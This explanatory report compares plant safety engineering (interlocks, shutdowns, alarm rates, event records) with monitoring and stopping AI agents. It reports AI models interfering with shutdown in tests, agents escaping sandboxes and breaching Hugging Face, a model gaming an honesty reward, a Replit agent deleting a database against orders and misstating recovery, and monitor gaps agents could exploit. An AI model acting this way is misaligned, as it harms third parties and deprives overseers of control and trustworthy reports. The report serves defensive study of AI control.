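Plant engineers can build independent interlocks because physical dangers usually involve something measurable. A tank overflows when the level gets too high, and a sensor can measure the level regardless of why it is rising. Engineers can set the limit in advance, leave a margin and test the sensor against a known value.

Limits on AI systems measure things too, but most of those things are only loosely connected to the harm.

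| Limit | What it measures | Harm it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| High-level trip on a tank | Liquid level | A leak lower down |
| Spending cap | Money charged | A cheap action that does great damage |
| File permission | Which folder the agent opens, and whether it may write there | A wrong figure in a file it is allowed to edit |
| Blocked network access | Whether a connection opens | False results that a person then sends out |
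| Guard model | Nothing directly; it produces a score from text | Anything it misjudges |

A guard model scores a description of what the agent is doing, unlike a level sensor, which responds to the liquid itself. A developer can set a threshold for the score, as for an instrument reading, but if an attacker or the agent can change the description without changing the action, the score can fall while the danger stays the same.

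When an agent works on physical equipment, the plant already has something better to measure. Taukoor and colleagues' final check can use the light curtain, and the water works can limit the flow of chlorine whatever the agent proposes. Some office work also involves a quantity that a barrier can check, such as the size of a payment. A bank could refuse any transfer above a fixed amount and add up smaller transfers in case the agent splits a large payment.

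Designing a barrier gets harder when the same harm can happen in several ways. A company might let an agent delete no more than ten files an hour, a limit that is easy to count and test. But the agent could do as much damage by overwriting a thousand files with blank pages, which the counter would not record as deletions.

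## Emergency shutdown: is there a safe state to stop in?

Once an agent has got past its limits and is overwriting files, the only option left is to stop it. Plants have the same last resort, but their engineers have to decide in advance what condition triggers the shutdown, what state the plant should end in, what equipment will take it there if the normal controls have failed, and what people must check before a restart.

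On the example tank, the trigger is a level of 95%, the safe state is a closed inlet, and a spring can close the valve even if the electronics are dead. In a plant full of high-pressure gas, an emergency shutdown usually closes valves that split the plant into sections, so that a fire can burn only what is in its own section. Other valves then release the gas to a flare, which burns it off. A typical target is to bring the pressure below 7 bar or half the design pressure, whichever is lower, within 15 minutes. Venting every section at once might overload the flare, so engineers sometimes stagger the releases.

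Restarting is easy to get wrong because a stopped plant looks safe and is losing money. A manual reset achieves little if the person doing it doesn't know why the plant tripped. The Saudi plant that hackers attacked in 2017 shut down twice, so whoever restarted it after the first trip had presumably not found the malware.

### A reactor with no safe off switch

Some equipment is dangerous to stop suddenly. In *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, Gary Rathwell, an engineer with more than 40 years of experience on industrial projects, describes a high-pressure reactor that made polyethylene, a common plastic. By 1980, digital controls could steady such fast processes better than operators. If the controls failed, an operator couldn't correct the pressure quickly enough to prevent a "decomp release", in which the ethylene gas breaks down explosively. These releases were known to break windows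 a mile away.

Rathwell writes that the obvious remedy, an interlock or a kill switch, would probably have destroyed the compressor house and killed everyone inside.

The engineers programmed fast automatic sequences that take over when the reactor's controls fail. The sequences detect the plant's condition, then ramp it down, hold it where it is, or resume circulating gas at high pressure. A single button couldn't do this, because the right response depends on what the plant is doing at that moment.

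Rathwell calls the result a safe state, but it doesn't meet the strict definition, because something has to keep controlling the reactor while it is held at high pressure. Holding it there mainly gives more time. The sequences also depend on working sensors and logic, which a spring-closed valve doesn't need, so technicians have more to test and more can break. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the simple stop could kill people.

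His account is brief, and he doesn't name the site or report how often the sequences ran or whether they ever failed. He also uses it to argue against government regulation of AI in plants, including proposals for a compulsory kill switch. The example does count against a rule that demands an instant stop everywhere, but not against one that requires each site to define and test a safe shutdown, which is roughly what the engineers at the reactor did.

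### Killing an agent halfway through a migration

Ending an agent's process usually takes one command. In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the command shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Even if the command works, the agent may leave a lot of work unfinished.

Suppose a water company has an agent move 100,000 customer accounts from an old database table to a new one, in batches of 1,000. The agent copies each batch to the new table, then deletes it from the old one. It has started a separate program, a sub-task, that e-mails customers their new account numbers. During the move, the agent also directs each online payment to whichever table holds that customer's account. The billing program still reads the old table and will switch to the new one at the end.

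During batch 41, a supervisor notices that the agent is garbling some addresses and kills it.

| What the agent leaves behind | What happens next if nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Batch 41, partly moved | The database cancels the partial batch and restores it to the old table |
| 40,000 accounts in the new table, 60,000 in the old | Tonight's bills go to only 60,000 customers |
| The e-mail sub-task, which has reached customer 35,000 | It carries on and writes to another 5,000 people |
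| Online payments that nothing now directs to a table | Payments pile up unrecorded, and customers who have paid start to get reminders |

Batch 41 is the only part that recovers without intervention. Databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent stops partway through one, the database undoes the changes, much as a spring closes a valve when the power fails. The company could try to put the whole migration into one transaction, but that might lock customers' accounts for hours, and it would not undo e-mails already sent.

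The payments are the part of this case most like a reactor that has lost its cooling, because the damage grows after the agent stops. If the EU's requirement for a stop "in a safe state" covered this agent, the company would have to decide which state was safe. Moving 40 batches back is less work than moving 60 forward, but 35,000 customers already have new account numbers. After 95 batches, finishing the job would probably be better. The right response depends on how far the process has gone, as it does at the polyethylene reactor.

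Whichever option the company chooses, an ordinary program has to do the work instead of the agent. The program needs its own password, and staff need to have tested it on a copy of the database. It also needs a list of completed batches, stored where killing the agent won't erase it. Before anyone restarts the agent, somebody has to find out why it garbled the addresses. If the cause was a hidden instruction in one of its files, the restarted agent will read that file again.

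Most of this problem comes from the order of the agent's steps. It could have copied all the accounts first and left the old table alone. Ordinary software would keep recording payments in the old table and pass any changes to the copy. The switch to the new table would then be one short transaction, and the e-mails would go out afterwards. Until the switch, the supervisor could kill the agent at any moment, and the billing program would carry on as before. The company would need extra storage and have to keep two copies in sync, but it would have a safe state for nearly the whole job.

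Some tasks can't be returned to a safe state by restoring a backup. An agent that negotiates with suppliers by e-mail commits the company a little further with each message, and a backup can't undo those commitments.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

When an AI system runs part of a plant, people can sometimes switch it off and keep the plant going. The safe state is then manual operation, which is possible only if operators can still run the unit by hand. A proposal posted on an online forum would require chemical plants to show that they can operate for 72 hours without AI and stay within agreed error limits.

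Under the proposal, a plant lists in advance the triggers for taking control away from the AI. Some concern the AI itself, such as corrupted sensor data or valves that start to swing back and forth after its changes. Others concern the process, such as a confirmed gas leak or a pressure close to its trip limit. Operators may also act on suspicion, for instance when the AI's advice conflicts with what they can see. Any one trigger is enough to switch the AI off or reduce it to giving advice.

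The operator at the console may declare an AI emergency without waiting for a specialist team. The shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off and whether to shut down the whole unit. Cybersecurity staff investigate, but can't veto an urgent safety decision. The plant's own trips stay armed throughout.

A plant also sets a target for the time to safe manual control, which it has to test in drills. The suggested example is that the unit must be demonstrably stable within its limits no more than 30 minutes after losing the AI. The AI then returns in stages. Staff find the cause, check the data and the model, and formally approve the change. At first the AI only gives advice, while people run the unit and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

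The proposal illustrates this with a tabletop exercise, in which a team talks through an emergency without touching any equipment. An AI has helped to run a distillation column for three years when it begins to push too hard and the operators switch it off. They expect to stabilise the column in 15 to 30 minutes, but it could take considerably longer. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI and has only seen this covered in training slides. Because the exercise is hypothetical, it suggests what might be worth looking for in a real drill but is not evidence of how long a real crew would need.

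The proposal also doesn't explain why the test should last 72 hours. Three days would cover six 12-hour shifts, so a plant couldn't pass by putting its best operator on duty for an afternoon, but it could lose a good deal of production. When a reader asked about the drills' costs and benefits, the author replied that they would vary by sector. A plant could start with shorter drills, or use a simulator, and still learn whether manual skill is fading.

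### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work in 2026 after their models got into other organisations' computers. Like a plant trip, these pauses had triggers, a scope and conditions for restart, though nobody designed them to imitate one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's summer pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI first stopped work in its research clusters wherever models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. According to OpenAI's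 *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

After incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic paused tests of unreleased models' hacking skills and some of the environments, or practice tasks, in which models learn by reinforcement. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models reached real systems because an outside tester's environment was misconfigured, and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing.

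| Company | What stopped | For how long | What came before the restart | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Resumed by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Resumed |
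| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Escape tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; no length given for external ones | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, stronger isolation, and rules for outside testers | Resumed by 31 August |
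| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | A classifier to detect and block escape attempts | Mostly resumed by 31 August; some awaited manual review or a better classifier |

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compares Anthropic's pause of several weeks with OpenAI's pause of two weeks. The difference in length is weak evidence of which company was more cautious, because Anthropic paused selected environments while OpenAI paused a whole kind of training for its latest models.

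A training run has a better safe state than most agents do. Developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can resume a stopped run from one of them. In February, a model Anthropic was training began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer, and gamed a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour began. Returning to a checkpoint works only if somebody knows roughly when the problem started, and it can't undo anything a model has done to someone else's computers.

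The triggers were much weaker than a plant's. OpenAI had defined its Critical level in advance, but it seems to have worked out the scope and length of the pause afterwards. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, the company's earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Its shutdown was like a plant stopping because of an alarm at a neighbouring plant. Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for such misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules.

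Both companies now have something closer to a trip. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. Stopping when in doubt is the right default, and resembles a valve that closes when it loses power. But the valve closes in seconds, without anyone having to decide. Anthropic's new classifier for its tests is more like the valve because it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

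OpenAI restarted training in August but paused again in September, a little over three weeks after the large run resumed, so either the new requirements had a gap or some part of the company's systems didn't yet meet them. Before the next restart, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

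That is a much more demanding test than checking that a policy exists, which is all the auditors at Buncefield did. But OpenAI ran the test itself, on its own repairs. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a separate pilot review, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published on 22 October.

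### What a false trip costs

A false trip is an unnecessary shutdown. In a plant, it reduces production and can also cause harm, because stopping and restarting expose equipment to conditions that don't occur in normal running. Too many false trips also tempt people to bypass the safeguard.

Engineers deal with this partly through voting, in which the plant shuts down only when a set number of sensors signal a trip. Suppose each sensor is stuck 1% of the time and sends a false trip signal once in ten years, and technicians repair the fault behind a false signal within a day. If the sensors fail independently, the voting arrangements compare as follows.

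| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 10 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | 5 years |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | About 3 in 10,000 | About 6,000 years |

The second sensor makes the plant safer but doubles the false trips. Using three sensors sacrifices a little of that safety but eliminates nearly all the false trips. No real plant would go 6,000 years between false trips, because a lightning strike or a careless technician can upset two sensors at once, but the advantage is still large.

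An AI company could also have its monitors vote, but it would gain less, because monitors with similar training are likely to flag the same innocent task as suspicious.

For a training run, a false trip is expensive but fairly safe, since the run can restart from a checkpoint. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to research, without giving a figure. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. AI companies also fear falling behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the companies' different approaches could put them on different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Plant managers face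 commercial pressure too, but losing a few days' production rarely decides who leads their industry.

Agents that customers use are harder to stop safely, because a false trip can itself do damage. OpenAI warns that its monitors may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. Users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex may get a chance to review the action and continue, but for companies that connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

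A long task like the water company's migration might set off such a monitor by mistake. If the company copied its accounts and left the old table in place, it could resume from the last completed batch and lose perhaps an hour, so it could tolerate a monitor that trips on fairly weak evidence. But if every false trip left 40,000 customers unbilled that night, the staff would soon want to turn the monitor off.

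## Alarms: can people respond to what AI monitoring raises?

When a monitor's evidence is too weak to justify stopping an agent, it can call a person instead. A false call is much less disruptive than a false trip, so designers may be tempted to allow many of them. Chemical plants added too many alarms for a similar reason when computers replaced control panels. Until the 1970s, each alarm took up panel space and engineering time, so engineers had to justify it. Modern systems let engineers add an alarm with a mouse click, which makes alarms effectively free to add (Institution of Chemical Engineers [IChemE], 2021), but the operator still has to deal with each one.

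### One alarm every ten minutes

Alarm management means keeping alarms few and useful enough for people to act on. A team reviews the plant's alarms one at a time. If nobody can name a response to an alarm, the team deletes it or moves it to a log. They rank the rest by how bad the consequence is and how soon it would follow. Later, they check which alarms sound most often, repair faulty sensors and remove alarms that have proved useless.

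HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* asks sites to set each alarm so that the operator has time to finish responding before things get worse. Suppose the level in the example tank rises one percentage point every two minutes. An alarm at 80% gives the operator 20 minutes before the pump trips at 90%. Moving it to 88% would reduce false alarms but leave only four minutes.

The two main guides, EEMUA 191 in Britain and ISA-18.2 in the United States, also give the number of alarms one operator can handle when the plant is running steadily. EEMUA's scale follows.

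| Average rate per operator | Alarms in 24 hours | EEMUA's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Over 1,440 | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | 720 | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | 288 | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Under 144 | Very likely acceptable |

ISA-18.2 gives nearly the same figures, listing about 150 alarms a day as likely acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. These are rules of thumb from industry experience, and a hard alarm takes longer to handle than an easy one. Averages also hide the periods when alarms come fastest. In IChemE's example, an alarm flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

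### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and upset several of its units. For about five hours the operators tried to steady the plant. A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The column filled, and liquid spilled into the flare system, where it broke a corroded pipe. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people were hurt, none seriously.

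Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, according to HSE's investigation report. If they split the alarms evenly, each had a new one about every five seconds, more than 12 times the rate that counts as a flood.

The alarms were only part of the problem. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and staff's attempts to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have had a chance to notice that liquid was entering the column and not leaving it, although the valve would still have been closed.

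The accident prompted HSE to publish guidance on alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Under the guidance, sites should measure their alarm rates against good practice, fix any problems they find and keep checking. Human Factors 101 warns that fixing an alarm system later is much harder than designing it well.

### A thousand alarms a day

A company that monitors AI agents can do the same sum before it hires anyone. Suppose its agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

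- true alarms: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- false alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

At one alarm every ten minutes, a console handles 144 alarms a day, so 1,009 daily alarms would fill seven consoles round the clock. Staffing them would take about 35 people, or five per console, to cover nights, weekends and holidays. Each console would get slightly more than one real alarm a day and more than 140 false ones.

A monitor that catches more of the harmful actions barely changes this. Nearly all the work comes from the harmless ones.

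| Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | Alarms a day | Share that are real | Consoles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 7 |
| 99% | 1% | 1,010 | 1% | 7 |
| 90% | 0.135% | 144 | 6% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 19 | 47% | About one-eighth |

The benchmark may be too strict for this job, because a plant operator also has a process to run between alarms. At two minutes per alarm, full-time reviewers could get through 720 alarms per console in 24 hours, so two consoles would be enough. The company could also group related alarms, so that if one confused agent sets off 30 of them, a reviewer needs to look only once. But faster reviewing helps only if people still notice the one alarm in 112 that is real.

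People in other fields have struggled to respond to frequent alarms, most of them false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. The teams couldn't act on 67% of them and considered 83% false. In hospitals, between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, depending on the setting. Staff understandably stop looking at the kinds of alarm they have learned are nearly always harmless, so they can miss a real one.

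By contrast, OpenAI's monitoring has produced few alerts. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months. About 1,000 set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the monitor, and none reached the highest level. That is roughly seven alerts a day, which one person could handle easily. So a flood of alerts isn't inevitable, at least for a company willing to set its thresholds high.

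A low count is reassuring only if the monitor misses little. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is a useful check, but it covers only incidents that somebody noticed.

### What people do with approval prompts

The best evidence on how people respond to warnings about agents comes from approval prompts. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

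People's settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed. Plants also allow bypasses, but they set a time limit and require someone else's authorisation.

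Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people read the prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

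These testers failed almost nine times in ten, while HSE assumes that a plant operator fails one time in ten. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures* describes plant rules under which a site can't claim more than a tenfold cut in risk from an alarm and its operator unless the alarm system meets a safety integrity level. The testers cut the risk by a factor of less than 1.2. If the people at the seven consoles did no better, they would stop about one of the day's ten harmful actions.

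The 13.6% figure warrants some caution. Anthropic published the figure to explain why it was replacing the prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than a developer would at work. The drop after 50 prompts could partly reflect who got that far, since people who click quickly see more prompts. But even if real developers did three times as well, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

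People do push back in other situations. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure safety, because a rejected plan may be merely clumsy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that experienced users automatically approve more actions and also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Nobody has shown whether this catches more of the dangerous actions than approving each step does.

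### Is an approval prompt an alarm?

Most prompts are not alarms by a plant's definition, because an alarm means that something is wrong and a prompt usually means that a command is on a list. The table compares the alarm on the example tank with a typical prompt and with an alarm that a monitor might raise about an agent.

| | High level in the tank | Typical approval prompt | Data leaving the company |
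|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The inlet valve has jammed | The agent wants to run a listed command | The agent is sending customer records to an unknown address |
| If nobody acts | The pump trips, and the tank may later overflow | The agent waits | More records leave |
| Response | Divert the flow to another tank | Yes or no, with no guidance on which | Cut the agent's network access and cancel its password |
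| Time available | 20 minutes | No limit | A minute or two |

The last column passes the plant's test, although a minute or two isn't long for a person to read a message and work out what it means. OpenAI's monitoring targets allow up to an hour in total, and an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that time. Under HSE's rule on time, an automatic system would therefore need to hold the agent while people investigate.

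An approval prompt works like an interlock that a person releases. Ignoring it is safe because the AI agent does nothing until somebody answers. But the user wants the work done, and saying yes is the quickest way to get it. After a few dozen harmless commands, approval is no longer strong evidence that a command is safe.

A plant's alarm team would probably delete most of these prompts, log the commands, and interrupt the user only when a check found something unusual, which would make the remaining prompts much more like alarms.

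### Ranked alarms in a simulated control room

Even good alarms can overwhelm people if there are too many at once, which is why plants rank them. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students, and they had an hour's training.

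*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the four groups of 23 people. The first group had paper procedures and unranked alarms, all shown in white. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were ranked, with the most urgent in red and the least urgent in yellow. The third had the same ranked alarms and its procedures on the screen. The fourth had both of these and an AI system that suggested what to do.

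The group with white alarms reacted more slowly, opened more screens than they needed and acknowledged more alarms. Some of them picked a procedure by trial and error because they couldn't tell which alarm mattered. A company that shows its reviewers a plain list of flagged actions can probably expect the same problems.

Ranking the alarms was not enough in the hardest scenario. The reactor was in danger of overheating, alarms were flooding in, and participants who called the supervisor were told to deal only with the reactor alarm, but all of them answered other alarms as well. Trained operators might have done better, but the Milford Haven accident suggests that they have a limit too.

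Participants had mixed views of the AI suggestions. Many preferred the written procedures and used the AI only when they were short of time. Some tried to follow both, thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI. In Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues' *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (2024), the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly higher than the better-equipped groups rated theirs.

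After noticing an alarm, people also have to work out what caused it and respond. In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 people who protect industrial equipment, such as water works and power grids, from attack. The interviews were meant to find out why few sites use the AI systems that researchers have built to detect such attacks. Two of the obstacles were that sites collect too little data and don't trust what vendors sell them. The practitioners also said they often struggled with the steps after detection, especially working out what had caused an alarm.

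AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. A monitor that reports a score of 0.93 has detected something, but the reviewer still needs to know what the agent was asked to do, what it did and what it could do next. Fung and colleagues suggest building AI tools that help with diagnosis, and running pilot projects that let practitioners see how a tool works before they depend on it.

### Sorting the alarms by machine

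The usual way to handle a flood of alarms is to have another AI model sort them first. Anthropic's auto mode does this with a guard model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Harmless steps, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without a check. For other actions, the guard model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, this time reasoning it through.

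Anthropic tested each stage on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent went further than the user wanted. The results would look like this if applied to the company with 100,000 actions a day.

| | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Consoles if people reviewed every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 9.3 | 8,500 | 59 |
| Both checks | 8.3 | 400 | 3 |

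The second check removes 95% of the false alarms but lets through one more harmful action a day. That is probably worthwhile, since staffing 59 consoles would be unrealistic. However, the 17% miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard model detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared copy of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the guard model's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed most of the dangerous actions in a test using deliberately vague requests.

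The guard model avoids one weakness of models that share inputs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. Text on a malicious page therefore can't reach the guard directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to persuade the guard.

People see very few of the alarms in this arrangement. When the guard model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. The software alerts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In plant terms, the guard is an interlock, and repeated blocks trigger the alarm.

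This means false alarms do little harm, but it also lets an agent retry a harmful action. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed would be 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because similar attempts tend to get the same verdict.

The guard model blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, doing far better than people. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the guard by planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the results to improve the guard, and the guard's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

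The study suggests that adding a person to the guard model would help very little. The guard model missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for the guard alone. The testers did worse on the commands that the guard missed than on the others, so their misses weren't independent of the guard's.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense for someone who reads carefully and sees only a few such changes a week, but much less for someone who has just clicked through 50 prompts.

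Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting how alerts are sorted to how busy the person is. Their example is a submarine technician monitoring security alerts. The system would hold back minor alerts while the boat is manoeuvring hard among other ships. It would show more when an outside connection raises the risk of an attack. The idea is untested, and they acknowledge that it could teach the technician to accept whatever the system does show without scrutiny. They would therefore keep every hidden alert for later audit and regularly make the technician review a sample.

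Random samples are a slow way to find misses, though. With both of auto mode's checks in place, the company with 100,000 actions a day would let through about 1.7 harmful ones daily. A reviewer checking 50 unflagged actions a day would see one about every three years, and might not recognise it. Planted cases would work much faster. The swapped prompt in Anthropic's study is in effect a proof test of the reviewer, and a company could run one every week.

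## Alarm history: can the record show what happened?

A plant's alarm history is a time-stamped record of alarms, including those nobody answered, operator actions and system responses. Investigators use it to reconstruct accidents, and engineers can use it to find faulty sensors and ignored alarms before an accident happens. An AI agent also leaves a record, often a far longer one. How useful that record is for either purpose depends mostly on what wrote it and who could change it afterwards.

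### One night on the example tank

Plant control systems typically log when an alarm starts, when an operator acknowledges it and when it clears. They also log setpoint changes, trips, commands to valves and pumps, and reported valve positions. A separate database stores sensor readings every few seconds. If the example tank's inlet valve jammed open one night, the combined record might include these entries.

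| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | High-level alarm starts at 80% |
| 02:10:40 | Operator acknowledges the alarm |
| 02:12:05 | Operator commands the inlet valve to close |
| 02:12:35 | Valve still reports that it is open |
| 02:30:00 | Level reaches 90% and the pump trips |

The fourth entry shows that the command didn't work. For the next 17 minutes the system logged no action by the operator, although diverting the flow to another tank would have solved the problem. The history doesn't record why, so an investigator would have to ask the operator, who may have been busy elsewhere or assumed that the command had worked.

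The times are only useful if the systems' clocks agree. Suppose the clock in the pump's trip logic is three minutes slow. Its log would put the trip at 02:27, when the level was only 88.5%, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the pump had tripped too early. Plants therefore synchronise their clocks. They also normally prevent operators from editing or deleting entries, and log any change an engineer makes to an alarm's settings.

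At Buncefield, engineers could have found signs of a faulty gauge in the level record before the accident. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the supervisors didn't enter this in the defect log. But a stuck gauge leaves a flat line in the level record. During a delivery at 550 cubic metres an hour, the level in a tank that size should rise by about nine percentage points an hour, so a flat line means either the level reading or the flow reading is wrong. A simple program could search for such cases every morning.

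That kind of check matters because even a protected record can contain false readings. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open.

### Logs, transcripts and the model's own account

An agent's record has several parts, and they differ in how much they prove.

| Record | What writes it | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of a database or network gateway | Software separate from the agent | Which commands arrived, when, and from which login | Several agents may share a login, or an action may take a route that nobody logs |
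| File history | The storage system | What changed in each file | It doesn't show why |
| Transcript of tool calls | The software that runs the agent | Commands the agent issued and the results it received | An agent with enough access may tamper with it |
| Written reasoning | The model | What the model was working through before it acted | It may be incomplete or wrong |
| Messages and final summary | The model | What the agent told the user | It may be false |

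A case from July 2025 shows why the last row needs care. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to make no more changes. By Lemkin's public account, the agent told him a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive also said publicly that the company had backups.

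The agent may have been wrong about how Replit worked, so the episode doesn't show that it lied. But if Lemkin had treated its message as a record, he would have given up on data he could recover. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. That explanation is no better as evidence, because the agent produced it after the event, just as it did the false claim about recovery.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This is more useful than an explanation given afterwards, but weaker evidence than a sensor reading. The reasoning can leave out something that affected the decision, and nobody can check it against a known motive the way a technician can check a level sensor against a known level.

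The quality of this evidence can also change from one model to the next, whereas replacing a tank doesn't normally make its gauge less accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that bad behaviour had become harder to detect by watching the model.

### How two companies found that they had the same incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a much larger test of what agents' records can show. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

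On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

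Neither company could identify the attacker from its own records alone. They identified the attacker by comparing their records, which would have been much harder if Hugging Face had logged less.

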